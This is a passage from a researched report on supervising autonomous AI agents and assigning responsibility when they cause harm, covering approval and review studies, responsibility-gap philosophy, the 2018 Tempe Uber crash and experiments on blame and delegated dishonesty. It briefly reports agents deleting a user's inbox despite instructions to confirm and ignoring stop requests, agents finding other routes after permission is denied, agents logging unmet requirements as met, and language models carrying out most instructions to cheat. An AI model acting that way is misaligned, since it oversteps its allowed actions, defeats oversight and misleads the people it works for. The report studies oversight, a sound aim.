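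But interruptions reflect only the problems that people notice. Suppose a new user's agent needs correcting in 10 of 100 turns, and the user interrupts five times. A more experienced user gives the agent harder work, so the agent needs correcting in 27 of 100 turns, and the user interrupts nine times. The second user interrupts almost twice as often but catches a third of the problems instead of half. Anthropic acknowledges that harder tasks may explain some of the rise in interruptions.

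The product's settings could explain some of it too. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so a new user could correct the agent when it asked. With automatic approval, the user has to interrupt the agent to make the same correction. Automatic approval also doesn't necessarily mean that people have come to trust the agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver.

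Supervision may be getting better at correcting an agent's approach but worse at preventing immediate damage. Experienced users are probably good at noticing when an agent has spent ten minutes on the wrong approach, and they can interrupt to correct it. Interrupting is much less useful when a command deletes a folder before anyone has read the command. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and did not stop when she told it to.

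To find out which change matters more, Anthropic would need to compare how many harmful actions get past new and experienced users on equally difficult work, because the interruption rate alone doesn't show this.

### Reviewing the finished work

A user could check the result instead of the individual steps. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a redesigned log that marked each of the task's requirements as met, unknown or contradicted and linked it to the evidence. The log helped reviewers find a web-browsing agent's errors faster. Reviewers had about five minutes per answer and could use a web browser to check it.

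Reviewers judged 73 per cent of answers correctly with the original log and 77 per cent with the new one. Half the answers were wrong, and the published averages imply that reviewers caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each log. The new log scored higher only because reviewers rejected no correct answers with it, compared with two with the original.

The new design also made people surer of their mistakes, as their average confidence ratings on a scale from 1 to 7 show:

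| Reviewer's decision | Original log | New design |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a correct answer | 5.1 | 4.7 |
| Accepted a wrong answer | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Rejected a wrong answer | 3.5 | 4.2 |

With the original log, people felt less sure when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a correct one. That doubt could have prompted them to look again or ask a colleague. With the new design, they felt about equally sure in both cases. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect the green ticks beside the requirements contributed to this, because the design showed a tick whenever the agent had logged a requirement as met, even if it had not met it.

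In the earlier trial of three summaries, reviewers caught 65 per cent of wrong answers with the list of requirements and assumptions and 39 per cent with the flowchart. Each summary came with different tasks, so some of the gap may be due to task difficulty. Reviewers also spent the longest on the list, about nine minutes per wrong answer, so it may have helped partly by making them look for longer.

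The assumptions are the most promising part, because they can reveal mistakes that the agent cannot detect. When 12 people used the original log to find the price of aquarium passes, only two noticed that the agent had assumed the family did not live in Washington state. An automated check could confirm that the agent had added up the prices correctly, but not where the family lived.

### What people can still supervise

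People know better than any automated check what they want done, so it makes sense to involve them when the agent is choosing a goal or an approach. A plan shows them many of these choices at once. The high rejection rate for Claude Code's plans suggests that developers do think about the choices, but the experiment by He and colleagues showed that people often miss flaws in how software will carry out a plan. Reviewing a plan therefore helps people catch misunderstandings, but it doesn't reliably show them whether the agent will succeed.

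People can also review a few high-stakes steps if the agent does not bury them among routine requests. In Anthropic's usage study, only 0.8 per cent of agents' actions through its public programming interface appeared irreversible. At that rate, 10,000 actions would include 80 irreversible ones. If those 80 included all 20 dangerous commands from the earlier example, a person who reviewed only the irreversible actions would find danger in one request out of four instead of one in 500, so refusing would no longer be a rare exception.

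This calculation depends on software sorting the actions correctly, since a dangerous step mislabelled as reversible would never reach the person. No study described here has tested whether people catch more danger when they see only the irreversible steps. But the approach matches what developers say they want. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65 per cent wanted agents to check with them before changing critical, live or security-sensitive code. Anthropic also advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, even when its automated check is on.

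The complacency experiment suggests that people should give such a review their full attention. An agent could wait until the developer reaches a break before asking them to approve an irreversible step, instead of asking while they are busy with something else. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that the request show whether the user can undo the action.

A refusal also has to cover other ways of getting the same result, because agents look for another route when a user denies them permission, according to the same study. If Ines refuses to let her agent buy a non-refundable ticket from the airline, and it buys the same ticket through a booking site, she has supervised the request properly but still lost control of the outcome. Anthropic argues against laws requiring people to approve every action, because they could slow work down without making it safer. The company has a commercial interest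 in that view, but the experiments provide considerable support for it.

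## Who is responsible when an autonomous agent causes harm?

Philosophers usually hold people responsible for a harm only if they had enough control over what happened and knew, or should have known, what might result. A driver who has a first, unexpected seizure at the wheel lacks control, and a nurse who gives a patient a mislabelled drug lacks knowledge. Suppose a developer approves a request that looks like the fifty before it, and the agent deletes a customer's data. The developer is the easiest person to blame and could have refused the request, but may not have understood it. The people who trained the model understood it better than the developer did, but they weren't there when the request was approved.

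### The responsibility gap

In 2004 Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, argued that when a learning machine causes harm, there may be nobody who meets these conditions. His argument has three steps:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control it.
2. A learning machine's behaviour depends on what it has learned, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict it.
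3. Neither of them is therefore responsible for what it does.

Matthias argued that society would have to either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept harms for which nobody is responsible under the usual ideas of responsibility. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies this argument to today's AI agents. Because users, developers and deployers all lack complete control over an agent, it could commit a crime for which nobody is responsible.

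Matthias's argument depends on how specifically people must be able to predict a harm to be responsible for it. Nobody could have known that Ines's agent would book the wrong Thursday on a particular day in March, but anyone who has tested such agents knows that they sometimes get dates wrong. In other cases, such general knowledge is enough. An owner who knows their dog bites is responsible for letting it loose, even though they cannot fully control it or predict which visitor it will bite. The argument is therefore strongest when even careful testing would not have revealed the kind of harm that occurred.

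Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have surrendered. It would be unfair to blame the programmers if they had warned that it could choose the wrong targets, or to blame the commanding officer, who did not control its choice. Punishing the machine would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow held that a war can be fought justly only if somebody can fairly be held responsible for the deaths, so he concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

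Officers already answer for artillery shells that miss, even though they cannot control where each one lands. Sparrow thought holding officers responsible became less fair as weapons made more of their own choices. His point is convincing for the aircraft he imagined, which had its own reasons for attacking, but less so for a weapon whose users have measured how often it misidentifies targets, because an officer can take that rate into account before using it.

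### Replies to the argument

The most direct reply is that there is no responsibility gap, because somebody chose to use the agent. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026), which discusses agents that break into computer systems, argues that people who delegate authority to an agent remain responsible for its foreseeable actions. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) places responsibility entirely on the people who configure an agent. Peter Königs, in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (2022), challenges those who believe in the gap to say exactly when it arises and why it would matter.

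This reply works for foreseeable harms, such as wrong dates and deleted files. It does not cover kinds of harm that nobody could have foreseen, or settle who is responsible when several people made choices. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) asks whether responsibility should lie with an agent's owner, the user who triggered its action or the organisation that deployed it. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that, among many interacting agents, a chain of responsibility may have no single end. Even then, people who could each have prevented a harm may share responsibility for it. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) raises the harder case of an agent with no human operator. Somebody must still have released it, but perhaps long ago and for another purpose.

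Another reply is that there are several gaps, which need different remedies. In 2021 Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguished four. Suppose Ines's agent sends a client's passport details to the wrong hotel. The gaps might then look like this, with one possible remedy for each:

| Gap | What is missing | Example | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | Nobody was careless | Compensation that does not depend on fault |
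| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain their part in it | Ines cannot tell the client why it happened | A record of the agent's actions |
| Public accountability | An explanation from a public body | A visa office uses the same agent and cannot explain its errors | Independent inspection |
| Active responsibility | People who know their duties and can carry them out | No developer had the job of testing addresses | A named person with time to do it |

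This division shows why paying the client may not be enough, because she may also want to know what happened. But the gaps are connected. If nobody tested the addresses because nobody had that job, whoever ran the project was probably careless, so there is someone to blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that no new law or technical tool could close every gap by itself.

People could also agree in advance to take responsibility. Nyholm and Lang recommend that, for medical AI whose workings nobody can inspect, the people involved voluntarily accept some responsibility for harms that are not strictly their fault. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), Baum, Kiener and colleagues argue that whoever sets an agent's task and limits should have to answer for its actions even when not at fault, because they had the chance to take precautions.

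Having a person accept responsibility for an agent gives anyone it injures somebody to turn to, but it doesn't make that person blameworthy. It could also be unfair. If a hospital made accepting responsibility a condition of employment, a junior doctor might have to answer for software that she could neither inspect nor refuse to use. Baum and colleagues' reasoning suggests that a person who had no chance to take precautions would not have to answer for the harm.

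John Danaher argued in 2022 that some responsibility gaps are tolerable, and even welcome. If two patients need the last ventilator, whoever chooses between them will wrong one and may carry that burden for years. Letting a machine choose could spare a person that burden. This argument applies only when every option wrongs somebody, which is not true of a misdirected passport or most accidents. Somebody also has to decide how the machine will choose, although they can do so calmly and in advance.

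These replies leave a much smaller responsibility gap than Matthias described. In most cases somebody could have foreseen the kind of harm and done something about it. The difficulty is making sure those people have the knowledge and authority to act before the harm happens.

### Meaningful human control

In 2018 Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for keeping an autonomous system under *meaningful human control*, a phrase from debates about autonomous weapons. Neither condition requires a person to approve every action.

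*Tracking* means that the system responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people. Baum and colleagues explain that a system tracks a reason if it would behave differently if that reason changed. A designer can test this by changing one reason and keeping everything else the same. If Ines's meeting moves from nine in the morning to three in the afternoon, her agent should no longer require a flight the night before. The designer must decide whose reasons count, since Ines may care about sleep while her firm cares about the fare.

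Long-term reasons are harder to track than immediate ones. Baum and colleagues imagine an agent that manages a research-group leader's diary. It has a good reason each time it declines a meeting, such as a full diary. But over a week it mostly turns away students, who tend to ask at short notice, even though the leader considers supervising them an important part of her job. No single refusal reveals the problem, so a designer has to examine many decisions together.

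*Tracing* means that at least one person involved in designing or operating the system understands what it can do and is in a position to be morally responsible for it. A designer therefore needs to make sure that a particular person knows how the agent fails and has the authority and time to act on that knowledge. An untrained person with a stop button would not meet this condition, and neither would an engineer who understands the agent but has no say in its use.

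The fact that an agent tracks good reasons does not by itself show who controls it. Everyone has a reason to avoid harm, so an agent that responds to that reason might not be following anyone in particular. Baum and colleagues take this worry from the philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp and answer it by tying reasons to roles. The diary agent, for example, should follow the reasons its user has as a supervisor of students.

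They propose that she write these reasons down before the agent starts, along with its purposes, its limits and the situations in which it must hand control back to her. She then inspects what it did and revises the instructions. If something goes wrong, the fault may lie in what she wrote, how engineers put it into software, whether the agent complied or how she inspected the results. This would help show who should answer for the harm. But the proposal is philosophical, and its final step relies on people finding errors in records, which they often failed to do in the experiments on action logs.

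### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. A safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was at the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's data and video. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

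| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | Predicted path or response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown object, changing several times | Standing still or moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle | Standing still, then moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer around it |
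| 1.2 | Bicycle in the car's lane | Emergency detected, braking held back for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle in the car's lane | Alarm sounded, gradual slowing planned |

The sensors detected Herzberg early enough, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time the software changed its classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not recognize that she was steadily crossing the road. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

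Uber's engineers had added the one-second delay because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. The driver was supposed to take over during that second, but the software did not alert her when the delay began. If the car could no longer avoid a crash after the delay, the software would not brake hard just to reduce the impact. Auto GCAS, the fighter-jet system, also waits to avoid needless interventions, but it then acts by itself rather than relying on the pilot.

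Vasquez could probably have prevented the crash. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had between two and four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding. Vasquez looked down about six seconds before impact and up again about one second before. While the car was moving, she had spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and the NTSB concluded that it had distracted her. Her lawyers said that the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat and that she was looking at a work messaging program on another phone, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). The camera filming her did not show the bottom of the console.

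Several of the company's decisions had also made a crash more likely:

- Uber switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking when its software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere. In a simulation by Volvo that assumed perfect sensors, the factory system avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.
- About five months before the crash, Uber went from two people in each car to one, which let it run more cars.
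- It had cameras facing its drivers but rarely checked the video. Even so, it had caught 18 drivers breaking its phone rules in under a year.
- It had no safety division and no manager whose only job was to assess the risks of testing.

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and poor supervision of drivers as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's decision to cross there and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. By law, the NTSB investigates causes and does not assign blame.

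Only Vasquez faced criminal charges. Sheila Polk (2019), the attorney for a neighbouring county, reviewed the case because the local prosecutor's office had previously worked with Uber. She found no basis for holding the company criminally liable, but did not explain why in her letter. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, in the *Arizona State Law Journal*, reports that Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

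The crash is a poor example of Matthias's responsibility gap. Nobody could have predicted the exact series of classifications, but engineers had chosen the delay and the rule that discarded Herzberg's earlier positions, and had switched off the car's automatic emergency braking. Uber also knew that people cross roads away from crosswalks, because it trained its drivers to expect this.

The two conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing, describe the failure better. Somebody crossing the road is an obvious reason to brake, with or without a crosswalk, and the software did not track it. Whether the tracing condition was met is less clear. Vasquez had completed her training and knew how the system worked, according to the NTSB, but she had no say over its design or the number of people in the car. Uber's head of operations handled safety alongside other duties. The company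 therefore had people who understood the risks and people who could reduce them, but nobody whose main job was to understand and reduce them.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that a human operator can similarly protect a technology's reputation by absorbing the blame when it fails, even though the operator had limited control over it.

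One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators thought the reactor had too much water, so they shut off pumps that were cooling it. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, and the reading they used instead was misleading. But news reports blamed human error.

Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009, killing 228 people. After ice blocked its airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots let the plane stall. At one point the nose was so high that the stall warning stopped, and the warning came back whenever they correctly lowered the nose. Neither pilot could feel what the other was doing with the controls.

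Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses, and the public blamed its software and manufacturer. Elish notes that these accidents became public only after months of investigation, when the cause was already known. She expects crumple zones to form soon after a highly publicised accident, before investigators have time to look beyond the nearest person.

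The aftermath of the Tempe crash partly fits this pattern. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber would probably not be at fault and that charges against Vasquez, the driver, were possible. But Elish's definition requires someone with limited control, and Vasquez could have stopped the car if she had been watching the road. She also knew that Uber banned phone use. The pilots of Flight 447 have a stronger claim to sympathy because they were trying to save their plane and had confusing information.

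The NTSB also criticised Uber's software and management in detail, and Arizona suspended the company's tests. When Uber resumed testing nine months later, it started on a one-mile loop with a 25 mph speed limit.

Vasquez did have limited control over her working conditions. She had driven the same route 73 times in autonomous mode, and the NTSB describes her long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. Her lawyer argued that, with only one person in the car, a crash had been a matter of time. The strength of that argument depends on how often other drivers stopped watching the road, which nobody knows because Uber rarely checked. Blaming Vasquez was reasonable, but she was a moral crumple zone in the narrower sense that she alone faced criminal punishment for a risk that several people had created.

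### Degrees of responsibility

When several people could have prevented a harm, it would help to know how responsible each of them was. In 2004 the computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a measure. If a person's choice was among the causes of an outcome, then:

degree of responsibility = 1 ÷ (k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other changes that would have made the person's choice decisive. If the choice was already decisive, k is 0 and the degree is 1. If the choice was not a cause, the degree is 0.

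Suppose three reviewers approve an agent's harmful action, and stopping it would have taken two objections. One reviewer's objection would have been decisive only if one other reviewer had also objected, so k is 1 and each reviewer's degree of responsibility is 1/2. If a single objection would have been enough, k is 0 and each reviewer's degree is 1.

More generally, if everybody approves and it takes m objections to stop the action, each person's degree of responsibility is 1/m. A company therefore reduces each reviewer's responsibility if it requires more objections, but not if it adds reviewers who can each veto the action. Experiments can test the separate question of whether people become more careful when they know they are responsible.

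The measure shows who could have changed the outcome, but it leaves out much of what matters in judging them. Three reviewers can each have a degree of 1, so the degrees are not shares of a whole and cannot be used directly to divide damages. The result also depends on whose choices the model includes. A model with only the three reviewers omits the manager who decided that one objection would not be enough.

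The degree of responsibility also doesn't account for what people knew. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a separate measure, the *degree of blame*, as the degree of responsibility a person should have expected to bear, given their beliefs when they acted. Suppose one objection would have stopped the action, and a reviewer thought there was a 10 per cent chance that the action was harmful. Her degree of blame is 0.1 × 1, or 0.1. But if she approved the request without reading it and assumed it was safe, her degree of blame based on her own beliefs would be close to 0. To avoid rewarding carelessness, the calculation has to use what a careful reviewer would have believed.

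The original measure hardly distinguishes between the people involved in the Tempe crash. The crash would probably not have happened if Vasquez had been watching the road, if Uber had left the Volvo's emergency braking on or if Herzberg had waited for the car to pass. Each choice was probably decisive, so Vasquez, Uber's managers and Herzberg, who died, would all have a degree of responsibility of 1. The measure doesn't account for who had a duty to prevent the crash or how easily they could have done so. After the crash, Uber changed the frequency of its radars so that the Volvo's emergency braking could stay on, and put a second person back in the car.

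## Whom do people blame, and does being answerable make them more careful?

Prosecutors took two and a half years to charge anyone over the Tempe crash. People who use an agent, or read about an accident involving one, assign blame much faster and with less evidence. Employers often hope the prospect of blame will make people supervise an agent more carefully.

### Households that blamed themselves

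Alan and colleagues studied blame with Tariff Agent, their household program that could suggest an electricity tariff, switch tariffs and report it, or switch silently. They gave each participant a budget, deducted the cost of the household's electricity every day, and paid out the remainder as a shopping voucher. A bad tariff therefore lost participants money, although their real bills did not change. In the first study, 10 people used the program for 14 days with a budget of £30. In the second, 12 people used it for 42 days with £80.

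Everybody started with the program only making suggestions. Five people in the first study and four in the second later let it switch tariffs and report back, while the other eight in the second study kept to suggestions. Nobody in either study chose to let it switch tariffs without telling them.

In the second study, the program picked the best tariff 65 per cent of the time. When the researchers asked about its mistakes, most people blamed themselves. One participant, Lucy, said about a change in her plans, "It is my mistake because I have not informed the system". Another, Gerard, said, "I think it was always my fault".

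Alan and colleagues conclude that people felt responsible because they could adjust how much the program did, and so felt in control. They contrast this with a 2014 study by Stout, Dennis and Wells, which suggested that people see delegation as a way to shift blame onto the software.

Another possibility is that people took the blame for a crude predictor's errors. The program assumed that a household would use as much electricity as it had the day before. Users could correct this prediction on a website. They did so 110 times, and 85 of those corrections led to the best tariff. If the 65 per cent figure covers all 12 households on all 42 days, the program was wrong on about 176 of 504 occasions. Only 25 of those errors followed a user's own prediction, and the other 150 or so came from the program's assumption.

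Lucy's self-blame still makes sense, because she had information that the program could not have had. Other errors were nobody's fault. One participant, a priest, had many unexpected visitors, and neither he nor any software could have predicted how much electricity they would use. The researchers chose a simple prediction method because more sophisticated ones had predicted consumption poorly and because they thought people would find it easier to understand. Yet several people believed the program was learning their habits, even though its home page explained the method. Gerard was among those who did not know how it made its predictions, so he had no good basis for judging that its errors were always his fault.

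The study cannot show that adjustable autonomy made people feel responsible. Eight of the 12 participants never let the program switch for them, so they had approved or chosen their tariffs themselves. All participants could also correct the predictions, and Lucy mentioned this rather than the autonomy setting. To separate the effects of these two features, researchers could give some households adjustable autonomy but no way to correct predictions, and give others the reverse. They would also need to vary who runs the program. Participants knew a university ran this one, and many wanted the government or an independent body to run a real version. They might have been quicker to blame an energy company.

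Feeling responsible did not make people check every day. They corrected the prediction on about 22 per cent of days, and one participant decided that doing it daily was not worth the effort. Gerard concluded from his mistakes that he should trust the machine more than himself and "just leave it alone".

### When a person and a machine both fail

Strangers also tend to blame the person, at least when a human and a machine share control. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad and Levine (2020) asked Americans to read stories about a car that had killed a pedestrian. The car had a main driver and a second driver who monitored the first, and either could be a human or a machine. In some stories, the main driver was on a safe course until the second driver steered the car into the pedestrian. In others, the main driver was heading for the pedestrian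 and the second driver did nothing. Participants rated, from 0 to 100, how much each driver was to blame for the death and how much each had caused it.

When only one driver made a mistake, people blamed that driver. In the first experiment, making the mistake added 64 points to a driver's rating, and whether the driver was human made no reliable difference. But when both drivers failed, the human got a higher rating in all five experiments:

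| Experiment | Participants | What they read | Extra points for the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 | Short description | 16.9 |
| 2 | 382 | Short description | 17.5 |
| 3 | 389 | Choice between hitting one pedestrian and five | 3.6 |
| 4 | 375 | Realistic newspaper article | 10.7 |
| 5 | 2,000, representative of the US | Realistic newspaper article | 2.6 |

The gap was smallest in the experiment whose participants best represented the public. It was four times as large in the fourth experiment, which also used newspaper articles, so the format does not explain the difference, but who took part might.

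In the first experiment, a machine that was the main driver scored 68 when another machine monitored it, but only 57 when a human did. In both cases, the machine made the same mistake and its monitor failed.

Awad and Levine worry that juries will therefore be too lenient on manufacturers, and suggest that federal safety rules may be necessary. The 2.6-point gap alone is weak support for this worry, and jurors hear far more evidence than the participants did. The lower rating for machines with human monitors is a better reason for concern. It suggests that a manufacturer could reduce its own blame by assigning a human monitor, even one who can do little to prevent a crash and who would then be in the moral crumple zone.

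Later studies suggest that people give too little weight to what a human monitor can do. In 2022 Niek Beckers and colleagues found that people mainly blamed the driver of a partially automated car for a crash, even though they recognised that automation had made the driver less able to avoid it.

However, the evidence does not support a general rule that people blame humans more than machines. In 2021 Matija Franklin, Edmond Awad and David Lagnado found that people blamed automated vehicles more than human drivers for mistakes in difficult situations. The type of harm may matter too. MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *The Algorithm Let Them Do It* (2022) reports that advice from AI made users seem less responsible for racial bias.

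### What people have to answer for

Skitka's report for NASA, *Automation*, gives more detail on the students who followed a computer aid's wrong advice in the flight simulation by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick. They had been told that the aid made mistakes, but they still followed an average of 3.9 of its six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. They did so even though they underestimated the aid's accuracy, putting it at about 82 per cent when it was 94 per cent.

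In 2000 the same three psychologists tested whether accountability would reduce errors. Different groups of students had to answer for their overall performance, the accuracy of their decisions, their speed, or their tracking, which meant keeping an aircraft symbol on a moving target. Another group did not have to answer for any of these. Students made fewer errors when they were accountable for accuracy or overall performance. Accountability for speed or tracking did not reduce errors, probably because it gave students no reason to check the aid.

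Adding a second person did not help either. In another experiment from 2000, Skitka and colleagues found that two-person crews were as likely as individuals to miss events the aid failed to flag and to follow its wrong instructions.

The results for professionals are weaker. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues gave airline pilots a similar test and found that imposing accountability made no significant difference. Pilots already answer for their flying every day, so an experimenter's request may have added little. However, pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reports the same link for students. This link may only mean that conscientious people both feel accountable and check their instruments.

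In a 1999 review, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that accountability is most likely to make people think carefully when they know about it before they form an opinion and don't know what answer their audience wants. They should also expect the audience to be well informed and to ask how they reached their decision, not only how it turned out.

Even this kind of accountability does not always help. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017), in *Justifying the judgment process affects confidence but neither accuracy, nor strategy use*, found that requiring people to justify their reasoning changed their confidence but did not make them more accurate. A reviewer who has to write a reason for approving each of an agent's actions could therefore produce a good record without catching more errors.

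*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes an experiment in which 52 students did a simulated combat task with an aid that was either 60 or 80 per cent reliable. Students with the less reliable aid made more mistakes identifying targets, but this difference disappeared among those who were held accountable. Accountability seems to have helped most when the aid made more errors.

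### Tests with AI

Few experiments have tested accountability with modern AI, and Wilkins, in a thesis, considers it unclear whether the older findings apply to today's systems. In *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, 40 people managed resources together with an AI agent. The half who expected to have to justify their strategy shared more resources with the agent and took more time. This shows that accountability can change how people work with AI, but not that it helps them catch an agent's mistakes.

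There is more evidence on whether having a stake in the task makes people more careful. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compared experiments on how people use AI advice. Five of those that found automation bias used online workers who had no stake in tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Three experiments that gave experts work like their own found much weaker signs of bias, and four others with suitable experts found none. The survey suggests that a major reason for the bias was that people had no incentive to review the AI's advice. But the experts also knew more than the online workers, so they may have found errors more easily rather than looked harder.

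Effort also affects whether people correct errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed labels suggested by an AI. They were less likely to correct wrong labels when this took extra work, or when they had a favourable view of AI. Tech Policy Press' *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop* argues that time pressure and productivity targets at work turn careful review into routine acceptance. If an employer makes staff answerable for an agent's errors but also counts how many cases they finish, staff have to answer for speed as well as accuracy.

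### Getting an agent to cheat without saying so

People also shape an agent's conduct when they give it instructions. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether vague instructions make people less honest. Participants saw ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for each point they reported. Honest reports paid 35 cents, while reporting ten sixes paid 60. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others had a simple program do it.

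| How people reported the rolls | Share who were honest | Share if they had chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| By themselves | 95% | Almost 0% |
| By writing a rule for each number | About 75% | Almost 0% |
| By choosing one of three sets of training examples | About 50% | 33% |
| By setting a dial between accuracy and profit | About 15% | 14% |

People who wrote rules had to tell the program explicitly to cheat, for example by reporting a six when the die showed a two, while people who used the dial only had to turn it towards profit. Köbis and colleagues argue that vague instructions make cheating easier because people can avoid admitting to themselves or others what they are asking for. In a second experiment, 801 people could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty rates were almost the same.

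The last column of the table is harder to interpret because only one of the dial's seven positions counted as honest. Someone who set it at random would be counted as honest one time in seven. Some of the people counted as dishonest may therefore have been careless, or have thought a middle setting was a reasonable compromise. Köbis and colleagues got similar results with different labels on the dial, but the problem remains. The fall from 95 to 75 per cent is better evidence that delegation itself makes people less honest, because people are unlikely to write six dishonest rules by accident.

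These experiments show what people did, not how responsible they felt. Köbis and colleagues also asked participants about their moral emotions, but the answers formed no clear pattern. People may feel less responsible when they delegate, which is a plausible explanation of the results, but the experiments did not confirm it.

When people wrote their instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter asked for some dishonesty, and they asked for no more from a machine than from a person. In a similar experiment about tax, participants wanted a machine to declare 82.9 per cent of their income and a person to declare 85.0 per cent. How explicit people had to be therefore mattered much more than whether they were instructing a machine or a person.

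Human agents carried out only about 25 to 40 per cent of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, even though refusing cost them money. Four language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, carried out about 95 per cent of these instructions in the die task and 60 per cent in the tax task. Newer models may refuse more often. But people who delegate to an agent that always complies lose the check a reluctant human assistant would have provided.

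Delegating to people can have similar effects. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes an experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber in which people tended to choose human agents who would give the least to others. But in the paper's own experiment, where participants had to contribute enough as a group or risk losing their money, they cooperated more when artificial agents played for them. An agent that follows a plan fixed in advance can prevent people from backing out midway. Delegation can therefore encourage selfishness or restrain it, depending on what people commit the agent to do.

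People may not treat someone worse for choosing to delegate a decision to a language model. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, participants were about as generous when a partner had chosen to let a model decide as when the model had taken over at random. Their scores on an index of prosocial behaviour, 0.53 and 0.55 respectively, did not differ significantly.

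### When a duty makes checking worthwhile

A simple calculation helps to explain why accountability improves oversight in some cases and only moves the blame in others. Let p be the chance that an agent's output is wrong, q the chance that a check would catch the error, L the cost to the user of an error that gets through, and c the cost of checking. The user gains from checking if:

p × q × L > c

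In the earlier example, where Ines was right to stop checking her bookings, p was 0.02, L was 30 minutes and c was two minutes. Even a check that caught every error would have saved her only 0.02 × 1 × 30 = 0.6 minutes per booking. Suppose her firm now makes her explain and repair every wrong booking, which takes three hours. The same check then saves her 0.02 × 1 × 180 = 3.6 minutes per booking, more than the two minutes it takes, so she has good reason to do it.

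But if the errors are hard to see and she would catch only a quarter of them, a check saves her only 0.9 minutes. She will still skip it, so the firm catches no more errors than before, and each error now takes up three hours of her time instead of half an hour. If the firm displayed the meeting date beside the flight date, and this helped her catch 80 per cent of errors, a check would save her about 2.9 minutes and become worthwhile again.

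This calculation fits much of the evidence, although people don't do it before they approve a request. Skitka's students could catch the aid's errors because they had accurate instruments to compare it with, so accountability for accuracy gave them a reason to check. Accountability for speed gave them more to lose by taking time to check. By contrast, when the public blames a driver for a crash that automation made hard to avoid, the driver has plenty to lose but had little chance of preventing the crash.

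The calculation does not cover people who want the agent to misbehave. If Ines's agent falsely claims a student discount for her, she benefits and does not want to catch the lie. Köbis's results suggest that she would be less likely to request this if she had to write "say that I am a student" than if she could move a slider towards "cheapest". The firm could therefore require her to state any exception to its rules in words, and keep a record of it.

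Rare errors pose a different problem, because people seldom have to answer for missing one. Uber's safety drivers had a clear duty to watch the road, but the company rarely checked whether they did. Airports deal with this by adding images of fake weapons to X-ray scans of real bags and recording whether the screeners notice. Ines's firm could similarly plant a wrong booking in one of every ten requests for approval and cancel it if she missed it. About 12 per cent of the bookings she saw would then be wrong. If she had to spend half an hour with her manager after each miss, a check that caught every error would save her an average of about 3.5 minutes per booking, almost as much as under the three-hour penalty. The firm would also learn how many errors she catches, without waiting for a real one to cause harm. The planted errors would have to be realistic, or she might learn to spot those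 and still miss the real ones.

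## How does the law divide responsibility among user, operator and maker?

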